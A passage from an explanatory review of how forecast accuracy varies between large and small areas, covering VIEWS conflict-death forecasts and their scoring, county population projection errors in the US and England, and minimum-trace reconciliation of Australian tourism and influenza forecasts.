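| 2023 | 6% | −134% | −12% |
| All six years | 13% | −13% | 0.2% |

Last year's violence helped predict a country's death toll, but for a single grid cell it was on average less accurate than a forecast of zero deaths. A likely reason is that fighting moves. Suppose a forecaster expects 60 deaths in one cell and none in the next, but the 60 deaths occur in the second cell. The forecast is off by 60 in each cell, a total error of 120, while a forecast of zero for both cells has a total error of 60. For the country as a whole, the first forecast is exactly right and the zero forecast is off by 60.

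The 2024 draft by Hegre and colleagues lists nearness among the qualities of a good forecast, meaning that predicting violence 100 km from where it happens is better than predicting it 1,000 km away. But the CRPS is calculated separately for each cell, so a forecast gets no credit for placing violence in a neighbouring cell. The version of Conflictology that includes neighbouring cells spreads its forecast over a wider area, which probably explains why it did better.

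The table supports the view that large areas are easier to forecast (question 1), but it gives only a rough measure of the difference. The country scores include Ukraine, for example, while the cell scores cover only Africa and the Middle East. A few extreme months also dominate both sets of scores. Nine of the all-zero benchmark's ten largest country-level errors were in Ethiopia and Ukraine. A better comparison would score both levels on the same countries.

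The choice of score also affects the comparison. VIEWS also used a version of the log score that sorts death tolls into 11 ranges, such as 0, 1–2 and 3–5. On this score Conflictology beat the all-zero benchmark at both levels, with 0.65 against 1.59 for countries and 0.09 against 0.11 for cells. Conflictology often gave some probability to violence that did occur, and the log score did not penalise it for how far its wrong guesses were from the outcome.

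### Results for 2024/25

Conflictology was leading for both countries and grid cells in February 2025, according to PRIO. For countries, Randahl and Vegelius's model, which estimates how countries move between states of conflict, was close behind, followed by one of Brandt's. For cells, the next best models were built by Mittermaier and colleagues at the Center for Crisis Early Warning in Munich.

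Mittermaier and colleagues, citing VIEWS's own leaderboard, report that those models ranked first among all contributions for grid cells by the end of the forecast year. They do not say whether their models also overtook Conflictology, which was a benchmark and not a contribution. The February ranking for countries covered at most eight of the 12 months, so it doesn't show which country model finished first.

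Neither ranking tests whether adding up cell forecasts improves the country forecast, or whether dividing up a country forecast improves the cell forecasts. One entry, by Fritz and colleagues, did combine the levels. It first predicts whether a country will have any deaths, then whether a cell will, and finally how many.

### One model for all cells or six regional ones

Mittermaier and colleagues forecast each cell in two steps. A classifier made of many decision trees estimates the probability that the cell will have any deaths. A second model, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many there would be. If the classifier gives a probability of 3%, 30 of the 1,000 draws in the cell's forecast come from the second model and the other 970 are zeros. The team trained separate models for each horizon from three to 14 months.

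This method suits data with many zeros because the second model learns only from violent months, not from the millions of peaceful ones. But the forecasts identified dangerous places better than they predicted when violence would occur. In one Cameroonian cell near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the draws were zero for a period when many people died. The models also tended to predict higher risk across whole groups of cells near active fighting, although deaths then occurred in only some of them.

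The team built three versions to test whether conflict follows different patterns in different regions. The global version is trained on all 13,110 cells. The local version consists of six regional models. An algorithm grouped cells with past violence into 11 clusters, which the team merged into six so that each had at least 1,000 monthly cell records with deaths. These regions do not follow national borders. The third version uses global or local components for each region, depending on their accuracy over the previous three years.

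The table shows average scores for 2018–2023, with lower scores being better. For Conflictology the log scores are VIEWS's own.

| Forecast for cells | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.436 | 0.077 |
| Global and local combined | 0.437 | 0.077 |
| Local | 0.440 | 0.090 |
| Conflictology, with neighbours | 0.448 | 0.09 |
| All zero | 0.449 | 0.109 |
| Conflictology | 0.506 | 0.09 |

The global version had a better CRPS than every benchmark in all six years. Its skill over the all-zero forecast was 10–12% from 2018 to 2020 but only 1–4% from 2021 to 2023, when a few very high death tolls dominated the scores.

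The local version had a worse CRPS than the global version in every year. Mittermaier and colleagues describe it as only slightly worse, but the average gap of 0.0045 is almost two thirds of the global version's lead over the best benchmark of each year. If that lead is meaningful, so is most of the loss from splitting the data. The result therefore favours learning from many areas (question 4), though each regional model still pooled data from many cells. The study did not test the main reason for having regional models, that they could use data available for only one region, because all versions used the same data.

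Mittermaier and colleagues report a much worse log score for Conflictology than VIEWS does, at about 0.86 instead of 0.09. The number of draws probably explains the difference. VIEWS adds one artificial draw to each of the 11 ranges so that no forecast can receive an infinite penalty. With 1,000 draws this hardly matters, and a correct forecast of zero scores 0.014. With only 12 draws, the probability of zero falls to 13/23 and the same forecast scores 0.82. VIEWS expands Conflictology's 12 values to 1,000 before scoring, but they seem not to have done so. By VIEWS's figures, the global version still has a better log score than Conflictology, and the local version is about level with it.

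### How much a small difference is worth

The leading models' scores differ only in the third decimal place. Because so many values are zero, good and bad forecasts get similar average scores, which mainly reflect how violent the year was. Across the six years, the correlation between the global version's CRPS and the number of deaths was 0.99998.

Mittermaier and colleagues used a simulation to find out what such small differences mean. They created artificial years with 157,320 monthly cell records, the same number as in a real year. The share of records with deaths matched each test year, from about 0.8% to 1.1%, and the tolls followed the pattern of past tolls below 1,000. They then made a nearly perfect forecast for every record by drawing from a Poisson distribution around the true toll, and damaged these forecasts in two ways:

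- **Wrong place or month:** they swapped some of the forecasts for records with deaths with all-zero forecasts from elsewhere. At 80% accuracy, 20% of the records with deaths had a forecast of zero, and the same number of peaceful records had a forecast of violence.
- **Wrong toll:** they moved the centre of the forecasts up or down at random, by up to 50 deaths.

With 2018's share of zeros and no errors in the death toll, the CRPS rose from 0.007 at 100% accuracy to 0.172 at 10%, or about 0.018 for each drop of ten percentage points in accuracy. With 2023's share of zeros, each such drop added about 0.027.

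In 2018 the global version's CRPS was 0.014 better than the best benchmark's. By these figures, that corresponds to about eight percentage points of accuracy, or some 100 of the 1,277 simulated records with deaths. In 2023 the lead was 0.009, or about three points. When the tolls were also very inaccurate, accuracy affected the score less than half as much, so the same leads would correspond to more than 16 points in 2018 and more than six in 2023. A seemingly negligible difference in CRPS can therefore represent a real improvement in locating violence, although three points is a modest one.

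Mittermaier and colleagues conclude from the simulation that their models' advantage is a real improvement and not random variation, but the simulation is less convincing on this point. It converts a difference in scores into a difference in accuracy, but does not show how much the difference would vary if a particular war had started a month later. It also leaves out tolls of 1,000 or more, and the real scores for 2021 and 2022 fall outside its range. The global version's lead in all six years is better evidence, since two equally good forecasts would produce such a run in only one of 64 cases if the years were independent.

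### Ranking forecasts country by country

An average over all cells can also hide where a model does well. Mittermaier and colleagues therefore grouped the cells by country, ranked the global version and five benchmarks within each of 80 countries, and averaged the ranks. This gives every country equal weight, so one very deadly war cannot dominate the result.

By CRPS, the global version came fifth of six, with an average rank of 3.70, while the all-zero forecast came first with 2.08. In about half of the cases, the country had no deaths all year. Most benchmarks then forecast exactly zero and shared first place, while the global version always gave violence a small probability and so scored slightly worse. The published averages imply that its average rank in these cases was about 4.9. Among countries with deaths, it came first with 2.43, ahead of Conflictology with neighbours at 2.83.

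Neither ranking is reliable by itself. For example, suppose a country has a 10% chance of one death each year and a 90% chance of none, and three forecasters put the probability of a death at 0%, 10% and 50% respectively.

| Forecast probability | CRPS, no death | CRPS, one death | Expected CRPS | Average rank, all years | Rank, years with a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 3 |
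| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 1 |

CRPS is a proper score, so the forecaster who states the true probability has the best expected CRPS. Ranking forecasters by their CRPS in each year is not proper, because that forecaster does not come first. When all years are included, the forecaster who ignores the risk ranks best, because a slightly worse score in a peaceful year loses as many places as a much worse one. When only years with a death are included, the forecaster who exaggerates the risk ranks best, because false alarms occur in the years left out.

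Exaggeration is unlikely to explain the global version's success, because it also had the best or second-best average CRPS in every year when all the peaceful cells were included. Its lead among countries with deaths is therefore believable, but it was small by the interval score, with an average rank of 2.58 compared with 2.68 for the all-zero forecast. The ranking by log score is less reliable because having only 12 draws seems to worsen Conflictology's log scores.

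Evaluators could avoid most of these problems by grouping countries by whether they had violence before the forecast, then averaging the CRPS within each group. Forecasters would know in advance which group a country belonged to, so they would gain nothing by exaggerating or hiding the risk. New conflicts in previously peaceful countries would also have a separate score.

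## Population projections: states, counties and smaller areas

Unlike conflict deaths, which are zero in most places and months, county populations are rarely zero and usually change slowly. Population records are also fairly complete and are checked against a census every few years. ONS, the UK's statistics office, puts the population of England and Wales on census day in 2021 between 59,546,000 and 59,684,000 with 95% confidence, a range of about 0.2%. Projections for small areas still have much larger percentage errors than those for large areas, so most of the difference must come from something other than poor reporting.

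Demographers usually call their figures projections. A projection shows how a population would change if certain assumptions about births, deaths and migration held, without claiming that they will. Readers often ignore this distinction. As the demographer Nathan Keyfitz put it, "a demographer makes a projection, and his reader uses it as a forecast" (quoted in Rayer 2008, *Population Forecast Errors*).

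### Births, deaths and migration

The standard way to project a population is the cohort-component method. It starts from a simple identity:

**Future population = current population + births − deaths + people moving in − people moving out**

The demographer divides the population into cohorts, which are groups of the same sex and similar age, and projects each in five-year steps:

1. Multiply each cohort by the share expected to survive the next five years.
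2. Add or subtract the expected net migration of that cohort.
3. Apply birth rates to the women of childbearing age to get the new youngest cohort.
4. Move everyone up one age group and repeat.

Suppose a county has 1,000 women aged 20–24. Over the next five years, 99.7% of them will survive, and a demographer expects a net 15% of the survivors to leave. The demographer therefore projects 847 women aged 25–29. If only 5% leave, there will be 947. The error in the migration rate makes the projection 100 women too low, while doubling the death rate would change it by only about three. The projection also omits the children those 100 women will have in the county.

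Migration within a country affects population projections only below the national level. If 1,000 people move from one county to another in the same state, both counties' populations change, but the state's and the nation's do not. ONS points out that most moves within England cover short distances, so they cross local authority boundaries more often than regional ones.

In three of the four sets of projections for England's 2021 population, the largest source of national error was projecting too many births. But for most of the local authorities with the largest errors in the earliest set, the largest source was net migration. In Camden, Sheffield and West Northamptonshire, it was a correction after the census that the Office for National Statistics could not attribute to births, deaths or migration.

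Random variation in individual births, deaths and moves explains little of the error in county projections. A county of 6,000 people might have 70 births, 60 deaths, 300 arrivals and 300 departures a year. If all these events were independent, the typical random error after ten years would be √7,300, or about 85 people. That is 1.4% of the population, while measured ten-year errors for American counties of this size average about 14%. In practice, moves are not independent, because families move together and a new housing estate or a closed mine can change the migration rate for years.

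### Florida and its 67 counties

Smith and Rayer, in *An Evaluation of Population Forecast Errors for Florida and Its Counties*, checked projections that their bureau at the University of Florida had made between 1980 and 2005. They measured accuracy by MAPE and bias by the average signed percentage error, which is negative when projections are too low on average.

| Years ahead | State, average error | State, bias | Counties, MAPE | Counties, bias |
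|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9% | −0.9% | 4.9% | −0.6% |
| 10 | 3.5% | −3.5% | 7.8% | −3.9% |
| 15 | 6.2% | −6.2% | 10.9% | −7.2% |
| 20 | 8.6% | −8.6% | 14.7% | −11.0% |

County errors were about twice the state's at every horizon, and both grew steadily. But the state results are for Florida alone and include only three 20-year projections. One ten-year state projection missed by 0.1% and another by 6.5%, so the state averages could easily have been different. The bureau also used the cohort-component method for the state but extrapolated past trends for the counties.

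Much of the county error was common to most counties. Every state projection for ten or more years ahead was too low, and so were most county projections. But the state projection made in 2005, shortly before a recession, was 6.0% too high five years later, and 85% of the county projections were also too high.

The counties' uncertainty ranges were too wide, unlike most of the intervals for COVID-19. The bureau designed them to contain about two thirds of outcomes, or 45 of the 67 counties, and they contained more in every case but one. The bureau based the ranges on past errors for counties across the United States, which may have been harder to project than Florida's. For the state as a whole, however, even the low projection made in 2005 exceeded the 2010 population.

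Nationwide studies that Smith and Rayer cite found average errors in ten-year projections of 5–8% for states and roughly 10–15% for counties. Smith and Shahidullah (1995) found an average ten-year error of 18% for Florida census tracts, which are statistical areas of a few thousand people. But errors do not always rise at finer levels. Ten-year errors averaged about 12% for 1,579 townships in Illinois and 10–11% for 1,837 small districts in Wisconsin, similar to those for counties nationwide. An area's geographic level is therefore a poor guide to its error unless we also know its population size and how fast that population is changing.

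### Separating size from growth

In *Evaluating Population Forecast Accuracy* (2011), Tayman, Smith and Rayer examined these two effects in 2,482 American counties whose boundaries had hardly changed since 1900. They extrapolated each county's population from past censuses in five ways, dropped the highest and lowest results and averaged the other three. The tables show the errors of ten-year forecasts starting from each census from 1920 to 1990.

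| Population at the start | MAPE | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | 20.9% | −6.0% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 14.4% | −2.5% |
| 10,000–24,999 | 11.3% | −0.9% |
| 25,000–49,999 | 9.5% | −0.5% |
| 50,000–99,999 | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 or more | 8.7% | 0.8% |

| Growth in the previous ten years | MAPE | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by more than 10% | 15.9% | −14.7% |
| Fell by up to 10% | 8.9% | −4.0% |
| Grew by less than 10% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
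| 10–24.9% | 11.5% | 4.0% |
| 25–49.9% | 15.6% | 6.8% |
| 50% or more | 27.4% | 15.4% |

The error falls quickly as population increases to about 25,000 and then levels off. Extreme growth rates tend not to last, which explains the bias in the second table. Forecasts that extended a boom were too high, and those that extended a steep decline were too low.

The regressions suggest that small counties have larger errors partly because of their size, not only because more of them grow or shrink quickly. Size alone explained 9.1% of the variation in absolute errors and growth alone explained 15.3%. Together they explained 24.2%, almost exactly the sum, so the two effects hardly overlap. At the same growth rate, the predicted error is about 10 percentage points higher for a county of 2,500 people than for one of 25,000, but only four points higher for a county of 25,000 than for one of 250,000.

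Population growth mattered more than population size, especially for bias. In a regression that also included earlier errors, region and starting year, removing growth lowered the explained variation in 20-year bias by 12.2 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for removing size.

Bias also depended heavily on the starting year, because growth changed in many counties at the same time. The median county grew by 2.2% in the 1960s, 11.5% in the 1970s and 1.0% in the 1980s. On average, forecasts starting in 1970 were 9.2% too low, and those starting in 1980 were 8.7% too high. Adding counties together cannot remove this shared error, which is the shared term in the error formula.

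Using a similar method, Rayer found that the average county error rose from 10.6% at ten years to 20.2% at 20 and 32.1% at 30. At 20 years, it was about 40% for counties with fewer than 2,500 people and 17% for those with more than 100,000. A more detailed model would probably not have helped much, since cohort-component projections of total population were generally about as accurate as simple extrapolations, although the county comparison covered only about five years. Planners still need cohort-component models to project population by age.

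### Checks against the latest censuses

A projection made between censuses must start from an estimate of the current population. *An Evaluation of Population Estimates in Florida* (Rayer, Doty and colleagues, 2021) compares the University of Florida's official estimates for April 2020 with that month's census. The university multiplies the number of occupied homes by the average household size, then adds people living in places such as prisons and dormitories. It estimates the number of occupied homes mainly from electricity accounts.

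The error was 0.3% for the state, 2.8% for the average county and 6.8% for the average area below county level, such as a city or town. The next table shows some of the size groups below county level.

| Population in 2010 | Areas | MAPE | Areas with an error above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 46 | 15.7% | 52% |
| 1,000–2,499 | 61 | 8.8% | 28% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 56 | 6.6% | 21% |
| 25,000–49,999 | 48 | 3.8% | 2% |
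| 100,000 or more | 45 | 2.6% | 2% |

These are errors in estimates of the current population, ten years after the previous census. A town's projection can therefore start from a figure that is already several per cent wrong. The errors also varied with growth. The estimates were on average 14.9% too high in areas that had lost more than 10% of their residents since 2010, and 9.4% too low in areas that had grown by at least half.

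The English evaluation tested actual projections, made from base years between 2012 and 2018, against 2021 estimates based on the census. ONS found the largest average percentage errors in local authorities and the smallest in regions. Errors also varied by type of local authority. The average error for London boroughs reached 7.5% in one of the four sets of projections, while for every other type of authority it was 2–3% in all four. Many people move in and out of London boroughs, which are not small by the standards of American counties. Camden and Westminster had large errors for their size, while the much larger cities of Birmingham and Leeds had small ones.

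Some of this error was in the starting figures. After the census, ONS lowered its 2021 estimate for England by 182,198 people. For most of the authorities with the largest errors, the correction was similar in size and direction to the projection error.

### From percentages to people

The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Results Released Today Are Generally in Line With Expectations* (2021) reports that the Bureau's estimates were within 1,000 people of the census in 69.1% of counties, but 15.2% of counties had an error of more than 5%. An error of 1,000 people is 17% in a county of 6,000, and a tenth of the counties that Tayman and colleagues studied had about that many people or fewer in 2000.

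An error of 10% is about 2.15 million people in Florida and 600 in a county of 6,000. If one resident in six is of school age, the county's error includes 100 children, or four classes of 25. This matters to the school board, which has to build or close whole classrooms, and the state total doesn't show where the children will live. Even a perfect forecast of the county's total might not be enough, since errors for single age groups are often larger. In the Florida census tracts, age-group errors averaged 20–29%, compared with 18% for the total population.

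For a water system, the percentage error matters more. If the county builds a treatment plant for 6,600 people and only 6,000 live there, each resident's share of the fixed cost is 10% higher than planned. Water systems last for decades, so the 20-year error is the relevant one. With an error of 40%, a place of 2,000 people could have 800 more or fewer than its planners expected.

### Making the parts match the total

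Agencies often make small-area projections coherent by controlling them to a larger total. In Australia, as AHURI's *Improving small area population projections* (2024) describes, the national projection can serve as the control total for the states, whose projections then control those for smaller areas. The usual calculation multiplies every part by the same factor:

**Controlled projection = original projection × (projection for the larger area / sum of the original projections for its parts)**

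Suppose a state's two counties will each have 10,000 people, but their projections are 12,000 and 10,000. If the state projection is 20,000, which is correct, controlling multiplies each county projection by 20,000/22,000, giving 10,909 and 9,091. The first county's error falls from 2,000 to 909, but the second county's rises from zero to 909. Controlling corrects an error that all the counties share, but it does not identify which county caused the rest. If the state projection is wrong, controlling also passes that error on to every county.

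Rayer and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why the Census Bureau's estimates for Florida have usually been less accurate than the university's. The Bureau controls its county estimates to a national total, while the university adds up its county estimates to get the state total. In 2000 the Bureau's estimate for Florida was 4.4% too low, and its county estimates were on average 5.1% too low. The university's state estimate was 1.8% too low, and its county estimates were on average 0.8% too high. In all five censuses from 1980 to 2020, whichever of the two had the more accurate state estimate also had the lower county MAPE. But they used different data and methods, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of controlling.

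In *Using Synthetic Adjustments and Controlling to Improve County Population Forecasts*, Tayman, Swanson and Baker (2021) tested two related adjustments by forecasting the 2010 populations of 3,106 American counties from 2000. Their basic method replaces separate death and migration rates with a single ratio for each cohort. If a county had 1,000 people aged 20–24 in 1990 and 900 aged 30–34 in 2000, the ratio is 0.9. Multiplying the number of 20–24-year-olds in 2000 by this ratio gives the forecast for 30–34-year-olds in 2010.

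| Forecast of the county total | MAPE | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| County's own ratios, unchanged | 7.8% | 4.3% |
| Ratios adjusted by the state's expected trend | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| Separate forecast of the county total | 6.0% | 1.7% |

The state adjustment changes each county's ratio by the same percentage as the state's. If the state's ratio should rise by 5%, a county ratio of 0.9 becomes 0.945. The adjustment lowered the error in 58% of counties, which suggests that a state forecast can improve local ones. But the Census Bureau published the state forecasts in 2005, so they may have reflected events after 2000 that the unadjusted method could not use.

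The last row shows the average of five simple extrapolations of each county's total. Tayman and colleagues then scaled the age-group forecasts to match that average, which also made most of them more accurate. This supports scaling a detailed forecast to a more accurate total for the same county, but it does not show that forcing counties to add up to a state projection helps.

Rayer's county data can be used to test a purely top-down forecast, which gives every county the nation's growth rate. Twenty years ahead, its average error was 27.8%, compared with 19.7% for a straight line extended from each county's own past population. Even in counties with fewer than 2,500 people, the county's own trend had the smaller error, 41% compared with 45%. For rare diseases, the larger area's rate would often give a better forecast in places this small, but a census measures even a small county's past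 growth fairly accurately.

The national rate did slightly better in counties that had been growing or shrinking by more than 15% a decade. Their past growth was also well measured, but unlikely to continue.

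## Tourism in Australia: making national and regional forecasts agree

Forecast reconciliation adjusts the forecasts at every level, including the top one, so that the parts add up to the whole. Agencies that scale population projections to a larger total, by contrast, leave that total unchanged. Domestic tourism in Australia is a standard test of reconciliation because its data come in four nested levels.

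*Cross-temporal coherent forecasts for Australian tourism* (Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos, 2019) describes 111 monthly series from 1998 to 2017: one for the nation, seven for states and territories, 27 for zones and 76 for regions. Each series gives the number of nights Australians spent away from home. The national series peaks every January, during the summer holidays, and rises from 2010 onwards. Both features are harder to detect in the regional series, which have more random variation.

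The regions also differ greatly in how many visitor nights they record. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation* (Hyndman, 2017), a talk by one of the method's developers, charts roughly 4 to 6 million visitor nights a quarter in Melbourne and fewer than 100,000 in Daly, in the Northern Territory. These figures are estimates from about 120,000 interviews a year, and only a few interviewees are likely to have stayed in a place like Daly. Part of any forecast error there is therefore due to sampling error in the visitor nights recorded.

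### Three forecasts that disagree

Suppose a country has two regions, and separate models forecast next quarter's visitor nights, in millions:

- **Nation:** 100
- **Region A:** 60
- **Region B:** 30

The regional forecasts add up to 90, not 100. This can happen even if the same software made all three forecasts, because it fits a model to each series separately. If tourism is growing everywhere, the models for the nation and for A may project that growth forward, while B's record may be so noisy that its model predicts no growth.

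A bottom-up forecast would replace the 100 with 90. A top-down forecast would keep the 100 and divide it between the regions, perhaps by their past shares. Each method ignores forecasts that may contain useful information, while reconciliation uses all three forecasts.

### The summing matrix and the weights

The summing matrix, S, records which regions belong to which total. It has one row for every series and one column for every region at the lowest level:

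| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 1 | 1 |
| Region A | 1 | 0 |
| Region B | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying S by the two regional figures gives all three figures, which necessarily add up. Australia's summing matrix has 111 rows and 76 columns. If the national figure is a population-weighted average, as in Dante, the top row contains population shares instead of ones.

The original, separately made forecasts are the base forecasts. A second matrix, G, combines them into new regional forecasts, which S then adds up:

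**Reconciled forecasts = S × G × base forecasts**

Everything depends on G. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, derived the G that gives the smallest total error variance across all the series. In a matrix of error variances and covariances, the variances lie on the diagonal, and their sum is the trace, which gives the method its name, minimum trace or MinT. The solution is:

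**G = (SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹ SᵀW⁻¹**

W contains the variance of each base forecast's errors and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. A series with large past errors has a large variance, so the method adjusts its forecast more.

### The example by hand

Let the error variances be 20 for the nation, 16 for region A and 4 for region B, which means typical errors of about 4.5, 4 and 2 million nights. If the errors are uncorrelated and unbiased, the formula reduces to dividing the gap of 10 in proportion to the variances, which sum to 40:

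- **Region A:** 60 + 10 × 16/40 = 64
- **Region B:** 30 + 10 × 4/40 = 31
- **Nation:** 100 − 10 × 20/40 = 95

The regions now add up to 95. Region B moves by only 1 because its forecasts have been the most accurate.

A weighted average gives the same result. Region A has two possible forecasts, its own 60 and the national forecast minus B's, which is 70. Their error variances are 16 and 20 + 4 = 24. The best weighted average of two independent forecasts gives each a weight proportional to the other's variance. The weights here are 0.6 and 0.4, so the combined forecast is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 70 = 64. Li (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, proves that MinT is in general equivalent to a set of optimal averages, one for each series at the lowest level.

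The next table gives each method's error variance in this example. "Equal weights" reconciliation treats all three base forecasts as equally reliable, so it moves each by a third of the gap.

| | Base | Bottom-up | Equal weights | Minimum trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 20 | 20 | 11.1 | 10 |
| Region A | 16 | 16 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Region B | 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 3.6 |

Equal weights make the forecast for region B worse, because they move a good forecast too far. Minimum-trace weights improve all three forecasts. Each forecast's error variance falls by a percentage equal to its share of the sum of the three variances, which is 50% for the nation, 40% for region A and 10% for region B.

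With many regions, the shares become much more unequal. Suppose there are 76 equally variable regions with independent errors, and the national forecast is exactly as accurate as their sum. Making the forecasts agree would reduce the typical national error by 29%, but each region's by only 0.3%. The regional forecasts improve so little because the national forecast contains hardly any information about a single region, whereas the regional forecasts together contain a lot about the nation.

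### Which level gained most

Wickramasuriya and colleagues applied their method to Australian tourism. Hyndman's talk, given two years before their paper, includes results at each level for forecasts one to six quarters ahead. The base forecasts came from exponential smoothing, which gives more weight to recent quarters. The table shows the root mean squared error in thousands of visitor nights, averaged over the six horizons, and how much it differs from the error of the base forecasts.

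| Forecast | Nation | States | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,757 | 402 | 93.5 |
| Bottom-up | 1,718 (−2.2%) | 404 (+0.7%) | 93.5 (0%) |
| Reconciled, equal weights | 1,742 (−0.9%) | 406 (+1.1%) | 93.7 (+0.3%) |
| Reconciled, variances only | 1,691 (−3.8%) | 400 (−0.4%) | 93.4 (−0.1%) |
| Reconciled, variances and covariances | 1,690 (−3.8%) | 400 (−0.4%) | 93.3 (−0.1%) |

Making the forecasts agree improved accuracy most at the national level and hardly at all at the regional level. This order matches the arithmetic for 76 regions, but the national gain was far below 29%. Strongly correlated errors would explain the smaller gain. If the direct national forecast and the regional sum are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them lowers the typical error by only 2.5%.

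Question 3 is whether a bottom-up forecast for a large area beats a direct one. Here, adding up the regional forecasts beat the direct forecast for the nation but did slightly worse for the states. Reconciliation using variances, with or without covariances, beat both methods at both levels.

The table also shows that larger areas were easier to forecast (question 1). With a national total of about 70 million visitor nights a quarter, the error of the base forecasts was roughly 2.5% for the nation, 4% for an average state and 10% for an average region.

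Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos found a different order in the monthly data, with reconciliation helping the regions more than the levels above them. They forecast up to 12 months ahead from 61 starting dates and compared the mean squared error of each series' reconciled forecast with that of its base forecast. Minimum-trace reconciliation lowered the regions' error by 2.4% with exponential smoothing and 7.0% with ARIMA. Their averages for all the series imply reductions of about 0.5% and 6% for the nation, states and zones together.

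The two results are compatible because they use different measures. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos averaged ratios, so a small region such as Daly counted as much as Melbourne, whereas large regions dominate an average of errors in visitor nights. ARIMA's higher figures may also only reflect worse base forecasts, which left more to correct.

Covariances mattered more here too. Using variances alone gave regional gains of 1.4% and 3.8%, a little over half as large as with covariances included. The study also reconciled forecasts over time, so that monthly figures added up to annual ones. Reconciling across both areas and time periods lowered the regional error by 3.9% with exponential smoothing and 8.1% with ARIMA.

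### What the method guarantees

If the base forecasts are unbiased and W is known, no other unbiased linear reconciliation has a smaller total error variance, and no single series becomes less accurate on average. These guarantees apply to averages over many forecasts, so reconciliation can still make an individual forecast worse. In the example, this happens if region B has exactly 30 million visitor nights, because its base forecast was then correct and the reconciled one is slightly off.

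The equal-weights version instead guarantees that the mean squared error across all the forecasts never rises, whatever the outcome. *Improving probabilistic infectious disease forecasting through coherence* (Gibson, Moran and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a national figure that is the average of two regions. The base forecasts are 0.5 for each region and 1 for the nation, and the true value is 1 for all three. Equal weights change all three forecasts to 0.67, which reduces the mean squared error from 0.167 to 0.111 but makes the national forecast, which was correct, too low.

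The same limitation explains the equal-weights row in the tourism results. The guarantee covers the sum of squared errors over all series, and the national errors are by far the largest. A method can therefore reduce the sum by improving the national forecast while making the state and regional forecasts worse.

Both of MinT's assumptions can fail. If the national base forecast is 10 million too high on average, the weights in the example make the reconciled forecasts too high by an average of 4 million for region A and 1 million for region B, even if both regional base forecasts were unbiased. Forecasters can correct a stable bias before reconciliation, but not one that appears only in the next season.

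### Estimating the covariances

Forecasters have to estimate W from past errors. For 111 series, W contains 6,216 different variances and covariances. For dengue forecasts covering Brazil, its states and all its municipalities, it would contain about 15.7 million. The data in Hyndman's talk cover only 64 quarters. With fewer quarters than series, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the formula, which requires W⁻¹, cannot be used.

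*The optimal reconciliation approach*, a textbook section, recommends shrinkage in such cases. Shrinkage keeps the variances and multiplies all covariances by the same factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.3, an estimated correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.18. The matrix can then usually be inverted, and chance correlations distort the result less, but real ones also lose most of their influence.

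Shrinkage does not solve the problem of sparse series. If a town had no dengue cases in the training years and its model always predicted zero, its estimated error variance is zero, and shrinkage leaves it at zero. MinT then treats the town's forecast as perfect and would assign the town none of the gap, even if the state forecast predicts a large epidemic. If a town had one outbreak in those years, all its estimated covariances depend on which other places happened to have cases in the same weeks.

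Forecasters also often assume that errors further ahead follow the same pattern as errors one step ahead and differ only in overall size. *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024) warns that estimating the matrix is not always feasible for complex hierarchies and long horizons. One alternative, structural scaling, needs no past errors. It assumes that errors in the smallest areas are independent and have equal variance, so the error variance for a state with ten regions is ten times that for one region. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos did not use it across areas because Australia's regions are too different. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) instead treats the matrix as uncertain.

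### Reconciling influenza forecasts

Gibson and colleagues wanted a method that would also work in a new epidemic, when there are no past errors to estimate W from. They used forecasts that teams had submitted to FluSight over three seasons, 2016/17 to 2018/19, for the nation and its ten regions, one to four weeks ahead. This gave 83 combinations of model and season. Many teams had forecast each area separately, so their regional and national forecasts did not agree.

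FluSight forecasts are distributions, so the researchers drew random values from them. Each draw contained 11 numbers, one for each area, and the researchers reconciled these numbers as they would ordinary forecasts. Thousands of reconciled draws form a new distribution in which every possible outcome is coherent.

They tested equal weights and weights based on population, which stood in for reliability. They tried each with independent draws and with draws sorted so that a low value in one region always went with low values everywhere else. The table shows the share of the 83 combinations that improved. The narrow score is the probability a forecast gave to the correct 0.1-point range, and the wide score also includes the probability it gave to nearby ranges.

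| Method | Improved, narrow score | Improved, wide score |
|---|---|---|
| Population weights, independent draws | 79% | 53% |
| Equal weights, independent draws | 64% | 65% |
| Equal weights, sorted draws | 51% | 90% |
| Population weights, sorted draws | 31% | 57% |
| Bottom-up | 39% | 59% |

The method that ranked best on one score ranked worst on the other. A team choosing a method before the season could not have relied on the 79%. Gibson and colleagues advise teams to test the methods on their own past forecasts.

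The gains were also small. With population weights and independent draws, the average narrow score rose by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median gain was about twice as large one week ahead as four weeks ahead. The median change was +0.0028 for the regions and −0.0008 for the nation, the opposite order from Hyndman's tourism results.

Wider distributions may explain part of this pattern. Mixing independent draws widened the regional forecasts and narrowed the national ones, and scores improved only where the forecasts widened. If the original forecasts were too narrow, widening them without reconciling them might have helped as much. The comparison did not include such forecasts, so it can't separate the effect of widening from that of reconciliation.

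### Probabilities and whole numbers

More recent work covers cases where the usual formula fits poorly. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) notes that MinT has an exact solution for bell-shaped distributions, and that other distributions can be reconciled draw by draw. Small counts are not bell-shaped, and reconciling their draws with MinT weights can produce fractions of a case. If a draw has no cases in either region and one in the nation, the weights from the worked example give 0.4 and 0.1 cases in the regions and 0.5 in the nation.

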